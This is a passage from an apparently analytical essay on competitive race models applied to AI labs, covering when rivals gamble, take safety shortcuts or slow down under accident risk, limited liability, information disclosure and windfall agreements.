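These results are about effort and don't directly cover gambling. In Vickers's example, a firm works hardest when it and its rival are both one step from the line, a position where both labs in the step game play safe. A follower two steps away, with its rival one step away, works less hard than the leader in Vickers's example and gambles in the step game. Some models let firms choose both effort and risk. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (Park, 1987) models a two-stage race between two firms with different innovative potential. The leader invests more, rivalry is stronger in the later stage, and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average. *Closed-loop equilibrium in a multi-stage innovation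 race* (Judd, 2003) finds that firms with several projects invest more in the risky ones than would be best for society. Its results hold for races with small prizes, where a firm may spend more or less as its rival advances.

Rivals may also hold back together until late in a race. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) analyzes two firms that can each start an irreversible research project while the value of the patent rises and falls at random. A firm that starts early may provoke its rival to start at once, setting off a costly race before the prize is worth it. In some equilibria, both therefore wait longer than a firm with no rival would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end. Under other conditions, fear of being beaten makes one firm start early.

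### When nobody knows where the line is

In the step game, labs' caution at the last step depends on knowing that one step is enough. Suppose two tied labs cannot tell whether the threshold is one step away or two. A lab that gambles while its rival plays safe wins 25 percent of the time if one step remains and 62.5 percent if two remain. Gambling is better than playing safe only if the labs think the chance that two steps remain is more than two-thirds, so at even odds both play safe.

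Uncertainty about how close the threshold is can restrain level rivals without restraining a follower one step behind. If the leader needs only one more step, a follower that plays safe is certain to lose, while a gamble gives it a 25 percent chance of winning whether the leader needs one step or two. Even a small chance that the threshold is that close is therefore enough to make the follower gamble. A follower that expects the threshold sooner than its rival does will also gamble earlier than the rival thinks reasonable.

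Uncertainty about distance affects effort even without a rival. Grossman and Shapiro's *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (1985) models a single firm that earns a prize only when its project is complete. If the firm knows how much work remains, it spends more as completion approaches, because it prefers to put off costs and because the prize is nearer. A lab that speeds up near a threshold might therefore have done the same without rivals.

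If the firm does not know how much work remains, its spending rises and falls with the expected value of the project. After each stage without success, the firm revises its estimate of the chance of success at the next one. If success now looks more likely, as when someone searching a drawer has only a few places left to look, spending keeps rising. If it looks less likely, spending can fall, and the firm may eventually abandon the project.

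Grossman and Shapiro also found that a firm prefers an uncertain distance to a known one with the same average. Suppose a prize of 100 loses 5 percent of its present value with each month of waiting, and ignore research costs. If the prize is certain to arrive in 12 months, it is worth 54 today. If it is equally likely to arrive in six months or 18, it is worth 57 on average, because the gain from an early arrival exceeds the loss from a late one. Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore make the race more attractive to enter, even though it makes a gamble on the last step less attractive.

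In some races, the finish never gets predictably closer. In Liu's contest, the chance that the leader wins in the next moment never changes, so only the gap between the competitors matters. A higher chance makes the contest more profitable for a follower but leaves less time to catch up, and the follower holds on at the widest gap when the chance is moderate. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the race had five guaranteed rounds, then a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Their results are therefore evidence about the effect of being behind, but provide little evidence about the effect of distance from the finish.

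The threshold may also be impossible to reach. In Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, firms do not know whether the innovation is technically possible, and they grow more pessimistic as the race continues without success. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) found that when results arrive immediately, investment stays constant until the shared belief in success falls to a critical level, then stops permanently. When results are delayed, firms cut investment and take breaks while they wait for them. A long race can therefore make rivals less eager, regardless of how close the threshold actually is.

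### When the race continues past the line

Now suppose that crossing the threshold brings no prize and only the lead afterward matters. A lab that gambles alone with one step left is equally likely to finish the round a step ahead or a step behind. If a one-step lead helps as much as a one-step deficit hurts, the gamble leaves it no worse off on average. So the value of crossing first is the only reason level rivals are cautious at the last step. The follower is also less desperate, because a safe move no longer means certain defeat.

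A threshold in AI might fall between these cases. If the first lab to automate AI research gained a permanent advantage, the race would resemble the step game. If the second lab followed three months later and could still compete, the threshold would be one more stage in a longer race. That race would be closer to the models of Anderson and Cabral, in which firms continuously earn income from their lead.

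The rule that effort peaks when rivals are level also need not hold in endless races. In Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), two firms innovate repeatedly, and only the difference in their number of innovations matters. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to make its leadership durable, and also when it is behind and wants to regain the lead.

Andrews finds the more familiar peak at small gaps in another continuing race. He attributes the difference to leapfrogging, which always gives the leader a reason to discourage its rival, and to the rising cost of catching up. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) shows that such predictions are sensitive to small changes in the parameters, which decide whether rivalry lasts or one firm becomes an entrenched leader. Predicting whether labs would keep racing after the threshold would require knowing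 how quickly a follower could copy the winner and how much income it would lose in the meantime.

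## What changes if an accident can knock a rival out before the finish?

So far, we have assumed that a lab whose gamble fails loses time but stays in the race. Suppose instead that a failure could end its race, for instance because its model did so much damage that regulators shut the project down. A gamble could then lead to first place, second place or an accident.

Let *V* be the prize, measured as the difference in value between first and second place, and let *D* be how much worse an accident is than second place. For a lab that cares about its average result, a gamble pays if

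gain in the chance of winning × *V* > chance of an accident × *D*.

The gain on the left side already accounts for races the lab would lose because of an accident. The same condition applies to shortcuts, and it explains why the value of second place mattered so much in the earlier example, where a shortcut raised a lab's chance of coming first by 15 percentage points but carried a 30 percent risk of an accident. If first place is worth 100 and second place 60, the left side is 0.15 × 40 = 6 and the right side is 0.3 × 60 = 18. If second place is worth nothing, an accident is no worse than losing, so the right side is zero.

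An accident should be compared with losing the race rather than with the lab's position today. The prospect of losing a business worth billions deters a lab only to the extent that the business would keep its value if the lab came second.

### Accidents in the step game

In the step game, a safe move advanced a lab by one step, and a gamble advanced it by two or none with equal odds. Now suppose each gamble also has a probability *q* of eliminating the lab before it moves. If one lab is eliminated, the other wins, and if both are eliminated in the same round, a coin toss decides the winner. For now, elimination is no worse than losing, so *D* is zero.

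When two labs are two steps from the threshold and only one gambles, it survives with probability 1 − *q*. Half the time it then crosses the threshold and wins. Otherwise it still needs two steps while its rival needs one, so it has to gamble again, and it wins from there with probability (1 − *q*)/4. Its overall chance of winning is

(1 − *q*) × [1/2 + (1 − *q*)/8].

Playing safe would have given it a chance of one half. The two chances are equal when *q*² − 6*q* + 1 = 0, which gives *q* = 3 − 2√2, or about 17 percent. Both labs gamble when *q* is below that level, and neither does when it is above.

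Level rivals stop gambling at a much lower risk of elimination when they are further from the threshold. With four steps left, being the only one to gamble gains a lab only about 3 percentage points even without accidents, and a 5 percent chance of elimination is enough to cancel that gain.

A follower is much harder to deter from gambling. If the leader needs one step and the follower two, a follower that plays safe is certain to lose, while one that gambles wins with probability (1 − *q*)/4. Even if nine gambles in ten ended in elimination, the follower would still have a 2.5 percent chance of winning. As long as an accident is no worse than losing, the follower gambles at any *q* below one.

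If an accident is worse for a lab than losing the race, the follower's gamble is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)/4 × *V* is greater than *q* × *D*, where *q* is the chance of elimination, *V* is the prize and *D* is the extra loss from an accident. With a 10 percent chance of elimination, the follower keeps gambling until the extra loss reaches 2.25 times the prize. For two level labs that are both playing safe with two steps left, an extra loss of about 35 percent of the prize is enough to stop either from starting to gamble. An extra loss as large as the prize would therefore deter the level labs but not the follower.

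A shortcut is worth a higher risk of elimination than a gamble is. Suppose two labs are tied, and one can gain an extra step by skipping a precaution, but an accident might eliminate it first. Suppose also that gambles in this race carry no risk of accidents. The table shows the highest risk of elimination worth accepting for this shortcut and for a gamble.

| Steps left for each lab | For a gamble | For a shortcut |
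|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 27% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 1 | None | 50% |

With one step left, a lab should refuse every gamble, but it should take a shortcut even if the chance of being eliminated is as high as 50%. These figures also depend on the accident happening before the finish. If a skipped test lets through a fault that appears only a year later, the shortcut doesn't reduce the lab's chance of winning the race.

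### Betting in secret, with ruin at zero

Labs in the step game can see each other's position. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) studies rivals who cannot. Its opening example is a casino tournament. All players buy the same number of chips and bet them against the house, and whoever has the most at the end wins a prize. Each player sees only their own chips, can stop at any time, and has to stop if they run out. The odds favor the house, so betting loses chips on average.

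Not betting can never be an equilibrium. If one of two players kept their 100 chips, the other could bet until they had either 101 or none, and would reach 101 chips 99 percent of the time at fair odds and about 98 percent of the time at moderately bad odds. No other predictable stopping point can be an equilibrium either, because a rival could aim just above it.

In the equilibrium, each player's final number of chips is random. With two players and fair odds, it is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and twice the starting number. A player can achieve this by choosing a percentage between 0 and 100 at random and stopping as soon as their chips have risen or fallen by that percentage. The chance of beating such a rival is proportional to a player's own chips. A fair bet doesn't change the average number of chips, so it doesn't change the chance of winning either, and neither player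 can gain by stopping earlier or later.

Unfair odds change the shape of this distribution. In the model, a player's holdings start at *x*₀, change at an average rate of μ and fluctuate randomly with a volatility of σ. The quantity *k* = −2μ*x*₀/σ² measures how bad the odds are. In equilibrium, the probability that a player finishes with less than *x* is

*F*(*x*) = (e^(*kx*/*x*₀) − 1) / (2(e^*k* − 1)),

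up to the value of *x* at which it reaches one. This is also the chance of winning for a rival who stops at *x*. It rises more and more steeply, so winning ten chips adds more to the chance of victory than losing ten takes away. The difference exactly makes up for the bad odds. A bet that loses chips on average therefore costs a player nothing in the contest, though it does cost whoever owns the chips.

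The average loss does not simply follow the odds. The table gives results for two players with a starting value of 1, calculated from Seel and Strack's formulas. The second column converts *k* into the chance that a player who kept betting would double their chips before losing them all.

| *k* | Chance of doubling before ruin | Highest value at which anyone stops | Average final value |
|---|---|---|---|
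| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 1.91 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.49 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| 10 | Below 0.01% | 1.07 | 0.97 |

As the odds get worse, each bet loses more, but the players also bet less. The average loss peaks at about 9 percent when *k* is just under 2, then falls to 3 percent when *k* is 10, where nobody tries to gain more than 7 percent. Embrey and colleagues list this pattern among the theory's robust predictions. If it carries over to technology, rivals waste little on hopeless projects and much more on projects that are somewhat worse than the standard method.

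The threat of ruin affects how equal players behave, even though ruin almost never happens. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, which extends the model to other ways of dividing the prize money, notes that bankruptcies have zero probability in the symmetric equilibrium. But many players come close. With two players and fair odds, 5 percent finish with less than a tenth of what they started with. The share rises to 60 percent with ten players, because a player then has to aim much higher to win. The absence of bankruptcies is therefore poor evidence that competitors have been careful.

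If the players start with different amounts, ruin becomes common for the weaker one. In Seel and Strack's equilibrium, the weaker player bets until they reach the stronger player's starting amount or lose everything. A player who starts with half as much as the rival goes broke 50 percent of the time at fair odds. If *k*, measured from the stronger player's start, is 1, the weaker player's chance of going broke rises to 62 percent and their chance of winning falls from 25 percent to 19 percent.

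The stronger player gambles exactly as they would against an equal, unlike in the models where a visible lead makes the leader play safe. A leader who stood still here would give the weaker player a fixed target to beat, so the leader has to keep their own result uncertain. Secrecy can therefore remove some of the caution that a lead would otherwise bring.

The model fits a lab's gradual losses better than it fits sudden accidents. A player's chips run down gradually, and the player can stop at any moment before reaching zero, as can a lab that is spending its cash on doubtful projects. But a serious accident may come without warning, and a lab cannot stop just short of it. The result also depends on players being free to decide when to stop as they play. Seel and Strack point out that players who had to fix a stopping date in advance would not bet at all at bad odds.

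### Penalties for coming last

*Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* (Gilpatric, 2009) showed that when contestants gamble because only first place earns a prize, adding a penalty for last place can eliminate the incentive to gamble.

A wider spread makes both first and last place more likely. In the earlier example of three evenly matched labs, the lab that tripled its spread raised its chance of coming first by about 10 percentage points. Its chance of coming last rose by the same amount, while its chance of coming second fell from 33 to 14 percent. The gamble is attractive if second and last place are worth the same. But if last place is as far below second in value as first is above it, the gain and loss cancel out, and any further downside to gambling makes the safer choice better.

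*Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) tested this with 237 people in groups of three. Participants could pay to raise their average performance, to widen its spread, or both. They bought an average of 5.5 units of spread when the winner took all 360 Danish crowns, and 3.8 when the top two shared the money and only the last got nothing. Theory predicted 10 and 0, so the penalty for coming last reduced risk-taking, but by much less than expected. Spending on average performance hardly differed between the two schemes, so the penalty did not make people less productive.

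The remedy fails when there are only two rivals. Last place is then also second place, so a penalty for losing has the same effect as a larger prize for winning.

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) finds that making prizes more equal can increase risk-taking. This is an exception to what Kim and colleagues describe as the conventional wisdom, that unequal prizes encourage risk-taking. Suppose four contestants compete for prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the organizer moves 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one. The prizes are now more equal, at 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25, but the model predicts more gambling. Contestants get at least the lowest prize whatever they do, so only the amounts above it affect their choices. Third place used to be worth 1 more than last place and is now worth only 0.25 more, which removes most of the reason to avoid finishing last.

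In the same model, punishing only the last contestant reduces gambling, but extending the punishment to the next-worst ranks increases it again. Contestants in the middle are then no longer safe, so they have more reason to try for the top.

Fang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 336 students, who built their own distributions of results around a fixed average. In groups of four, the standard deviation they chose averaged 9.2 when only the winner got a large prize and 3.8 when only the last contestant missed out. This difference supports the general link between prizes and risk. The experiment did not test the effect of a cushion, because the lowest prize was the same in every version.

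A penalty for an accident works differently from a penalty for coming last. A careful lab that comes last incurs the second penalty but not the first, and a reckless lab that wins without an accident incurs neither. A penalty for an accident raises *D* in the condition for a gamble to be worthwhile, which makes gambles and shortcuts less attractive. When there are only two labs, a penalty for coming last makes them more attractive, because it raises *V* and, unless it also falls on a lab that has an accident, lowers *D*.

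In the earlier example, care was worth more than the shortcut when second place was worth 60. If a penalty for losing cuts that to 20, care is worth 36 and the shortcut 42, so the lab takes the shortcut. If an accident then lowers the lab's payoff by another 40, the shortcut is worth only 30 and care is again the better choice.

Careful labs can have accidents too, which weakens the effect of the accident penalty. Only the difference in accident risk between the careful and the careless choice affects the decision. If care lowers the risk from 30 percent to 25 percent, a penalty of 40 reduces the relative value of the careless choice by only 2.

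### When there is little left to lose

A penalty also cannot deter a company that is unable to pay it. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose their investment but do not have to cover its remaining debts. If a company worth $1 billion causes an accident that does $10 billion of damage, its owners lose at most $1 billion, and the victims or creditors bear the rest.

This limit matters most to a company that is already close to failure. Suppose a company owes 100 at the end of the year and has assets of 90. If it is careful, the creditors take the 90 and the owners get nothing. If it gambles on a project that has a one-in-ten chance of raising its assets to 200 and otherwise leaves it with 30, the expected value of its assets falls to 47. But the owners have a 10 percent chance of keeping 100, while the creditors can expect 37 instead of 90. Economists call such a bet gambling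 for resurrection.

Gambling for resurrection, in which managers take risks to save a failing firm, resembles the follower's last gamble in the step game because the gambler loses nothing extra by failing. Seel and Strack distinguish it from their own finding that players in the casino tournament gamble even when solvent, to keep their results unpredictable.

Evidence on how often companies do this is mixed. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed US banks reduced their risk, contrary to the widespread belief that troubled banks gamble. The banks slowed their lending, issued shares and cut dividends, which also reduced their debt. This held in both 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, periods that had different regulations and included financial crises. A later version, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020),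 lists several forces that could outweigh the incentive to gamble, including regulation, managers' own interests and the value of a bank's right to stay in business.

Industrial companies sometimes behave more as the theory predicts. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) examines American firms hit by hurricanes. Moderately distressed firms responded by investing in risky, low-value lines of business. Highly distressed firms had even more reason to gamble but did not, because they had broken the terms of their loans, which gave their creditors control over them.

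A desperate position therefore gives a company a motive to gamble, but whether it does so depends on who makes the decisions and what they personally stand to lose. For a lab that has fallen far behind, much would depend on whether its backers could step in. Managers may also be cautious for their own reasons, such as fear of being fired.

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race whose length determines much of the outcome. Two teams need a given number of rounds to reach a final prize, and they share a smaller income in each round. A team that follows safety precautions pays a cost each round. A team that ignores them avoids this cost and moves faster by a factor *s*, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a disaster is *p* for a team that is unsafe throughout, and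 proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time.

The teams belong to a large population and tend to copy whatever strategy has been earning more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some teams always act safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Safe behavior then spreads only if

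*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

But two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, this level is 33 percent and the upper level is 78 percent. When *p* is between the two levels, all the teams would do better if everyone were safe, yet unsafe behavior takes over. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper level rises to 94 percent, because it is more likely that at least one team is unsafe and wins.

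The width of this range depends on what is assumed to happen after a disaster. In Han and colleagues' model, a safe team racing an unsafe one never gets the final prize, even if a disaster strikes its rival. In the step game, the survivor wins. If the survivor also took the whole prize in Han and colleagues' short race, the same calculation would give levels of about 59 and 58 percent, and the conflict between private and common interest would almost vanish. The dilemma is therefore much worse if an accident destroys the prize, or comes to light only after the race, than if it lets the more careful team win.

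In a long race, the income along the way matters more than the final prize, so speed makes little difference to the result and the chance of being caught cutting corners matters more. With *p* at 60 percent and *s* at 1.5, the dominant teams are unsafe in short races and safe in long ones.

Teams that copy their rival's last move help explain this. They act safely against a safe rival, and against an unsafe one they fall behind for only one round, which matters little in a race of thousands of rounds. Suppose the teams share an income of 4 each round, precautions cost 1, and nobody is ever caught. Copying then prevails over unsafe behavior once the chance of disaster exceeds 25 percent, but the teams would earn more if all of them were unsafe until that chance reaches 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. That conclusion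 counts only the teams' earnings, not any harm a disaster does to the public.

In the model, an unsafe team also faces the same total risk of disaster whether the race lasts ten rounds or a thousand. If each unsafe round carried its own 1 percent risk instead, the total would be about 10 percent over ten rounds and 63 percent over a hundred. A team that expected a long race would then have a further reason to be careful, while one that believed the threshold was a few rounds away could still hope to reach it without a disaster.

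## Do labs cut safety more when the race is close and everyone can see it?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a disaster harms every team, whereas the accidents considered so far removed only one rival. In this model, the race is most dangerous when the two strongest teams are nearly level, and it can become more dangerous when they know each other's strength. Later work suggests that both results depend on how likely a small lead is to decide the winner.

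### Capability minus safety

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*.

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the danger, because only the winner finishes.

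A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The losing team gets 1 − *e* only if the winner avoids a disaster, so it can suffer from the winner's carelessness even if it was careful itself.

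Suppose two teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is the better choice if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so in equilibrium

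leader's safety = Δ/*e*,

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The follower could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, but winning that way would be worth just under 0.3. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the two teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

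The follower never wins in this equilibrium, so all the risk of disaster comes from the leader, which cuts safety to keep the follower from catching up.

### What the teams know about each other

To calculate the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability was equally likely to be any value between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team can gain by skipping precautions, so risk-taking matters less than when *µ* is small. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

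Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2. Suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and both start out completely safe. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But the cut adds a one-point chance of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so both teams stay completely safe.

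If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The stronger team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A quarter of races have a lead of at least 1 and are completely safe, but the risk in the rest brings the average to 42 percent.

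The table gives this case and five others, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
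| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity and a greater role for skill both make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

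Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

Knowing everyone's capability can make teams more or less dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on the other conditions. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. If all capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. As *µ* grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Doubling *µ* from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are private, but only to about half when they are public. Public knowledge is then what Bostrom calls an information hazard,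 true information that causes harm by spreading. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge makes the race safer, as the last row of the table shows.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

In this model, a team that is ahead by the smallest possible margin is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. Their competitors are states developing a dangerous military technology, but the payoffs are the same. If a team's score is higher than its rival's by *d*, then

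chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

*m* measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. When *m* is zero, both teams are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 60 percent of the time if *m* is 4, 73 percent if it is 10 and 99 percent if it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

Luck reduces the reward for cutting safety. For two level teams that know they are level, a small cut raises the chance of winning at a rate of *m*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, so the gain is *e* × *s* × *m*/4. The cost is the extra danger in the half of races that the team would win anyway, or 1/2. The two are equal when

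*s* = 2 / (*m* × *e*).

With an enmity of 1, equally capable teams choose complete safety if *m* is 2, but a safety of only 0.5 if *m* is 4 and 0.2 if *m* is 10. The next table shows the results for unequal teams, again with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities.

| Lead in capability | Risk if *m* is 2 | Risk if *m* is 4 | Risk if *m* is 10 | Risk if the higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
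| 0 | 0% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 39% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 18% | 0% |

A close race is the most dangerous kind in every column except the first, where *m* is 2. In that case, evenly matched teams take every precaution, and the danger comes from unequal races. In those races the leader is completely safe, but the follower cuts its safety to improve its poor odds of winning, and it sometimes wins.

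Making capabilities public therefore leads teams that learn they are far apart to compete less, and teams that learn they are close to cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, public knowledge is safer until *m* reaches about 6.

An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives figures on either side of that point. When *m* is 4, the risk is 36 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 31 percent if both teams' capabilities are public. When *m* is 7, the figures are 45 and 47 percent. The rise in decisiveness changes the risk more here than the choice between secrecy and openness, which shifts it by only a few points.

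The reversal happens because teams respond differently to luck depending on what they know. When teams know they are level, even a little more luck makes cutting safety much less worthwhile, so they quickly become more careful. A weak team that cannot see its rival does not know whether it is hopelessly behind or nearly level, so it keeps cutting safety.

The draft links decisiveness in AI to how well researchers know the path to the threshold. If more computing power and known methods are enough to reach it, the lab with the most computing power has a large advantage, and decisiveness is high. If the threshold requires an algorithm that nobody has found, a weaker lab may find it first.

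Decisiveness may also rise during a race as the path becomes clearer. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much narrower, and the United States then spent heavily on the bomb and kept its work secret. But the country had also entered the war by then, so greater certainty is only one possible explanation.

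If decisiveness does rise, openness would be most useful early and most dangerous near the end of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different kind of model and reaches a similar result, finding that verifying rivals' AI research slows the race during development but makes its last stage less stable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of information with Cold War history. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and it built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Proof of the true numbers might have slowed the race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 sped up the race by showing everyone what Soviet engineers could do, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Both examples show a state speeding up,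 but they don't measure how far it cut safety to do so, which is the subject of the model.

In the model, a careless competitor can also make a careful one less careful. A state that fears disaster more takes more precautions, but it takes fewer if its rival is less afraid of disaster than if the rival is equally afraid.

### When a loser can cause the disaster

In both models as described so far, only the winner's technology is dangerous. But a lab that comes second may have a system nearly as powerful as the winner's, or may cause an accident while testing during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend on both sides:

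overall safety = *γ* × winner's safety + (1 − *γ*) × loser's safety.

When *γ* is 1, only the winner matters, and when it is 0.5, the winner and loser matter equally. The draft suggests that *γ* would be close to 1 if one lab suddenly found the decisive algorithm, and close to 0.5 if progress were gradual and the rivals finished with similar systems.

Teams are less careful when overall safety depends on every team's precautions, not just the winner's. A team's precautions slow only that team, but it controls only part of the overall safety. Countries have a similar reason to do too little about carbon emissions. In the first example, where two teams knew neither their own capability nor each other's, both chose complete safety. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each team's safety falls to 0.5 and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent.

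When enmity is below 1, a weak team that expects to lose still benefits if the winner succeeds. Its own precautions now make that success more likely, so it becomes more careful. But stronger teams become less careful, and overall risk rises in Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations. In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers and less to the weakest.

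The same summary notes that leading AI labs regularly published their results while investing heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. Uncertainty about the path to advanced AI could explain this, but so could customers who want reliable products or founders who care about safety. The observation is therefore weak evidence about which model is right.

### How much depends on the assumptions

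In both models, each team chooses its level of safety once, but a real lab can wait, watch its rivals and change its mind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. As a state learns more, it can achieve the same performance with less danger.

Whether a close race is more dangerous then depends mostly on the follower. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to win, it deploys at once despite the danger. In that case, catching up can make the race safer, because the follower can compete without using its riskiest technology. Falling behind had a similar effect in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment,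 where only the player who had an accident bore the loss.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, the follower stops deploying its most powerful technology once the chance of disaster per attempt exceeds about 17 percent. If an improvement lowers the chance from just above that level to just below it, the follower deploys and the total risk rises. Larger improvements can still lower the total risk.

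Repeated choices also make agreements possible. In *The IAEA Solution*, a follower can agree not to pursue a dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries, and under some conditions neither side gains by breaking the deal. Secrecy can hinder agreements, since Gan notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

The assumption that safety always slows development is too simple for AI. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a commenter argued that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. A model that ignores its instructions, for example, is of little use to a customer. If the first 0.3 units of safety didn't slow development, two exactly level teams in the original model would stop cutting safety at 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent instead of 100. Competition would still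 push them just as hard to cut the precautions that do slow them down, such as two more months of testing before a release.

Both models also assume that a team can remove all danger by slowing down enough. This may be true of a known fault that testing can find, but not of the danger of advancing the frontier, so the models are better suited to studying shortcuts on safety.

The last assumption is that only the first team receives the prize. Enmity already allows second place to have value, but the model treats it as fixed, and rivals might be able to change it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. This works like a cut in enmity because the winner keeps less and the loser minds losing less.

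Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each pledge to donate half of the prize if they win, and each values a donated dollar half as much as one it keeps. The pledge lowers their effective enmity to 2/3. With public capabilities and a *µ* of 2, the risk of disaster falls from 42 to 30 percent. Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from such an agreement when the race is most dangerous, because they then have the most to lose from a disaster. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because a winner with very powerful AI might be able to obstruct any court that tried to make it pay.

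## Will rivals slow down if a disaster would hit them all?

By being careful, a lab can protect itself from an accident that would harm only itself, but not from an industry-ending disaster that a rival might cause. Caution therefore benefits a lab less when the hazard is shared, even before we count the harm to rivals that each lab ignores.

### Why a larger disaster may deter nobody

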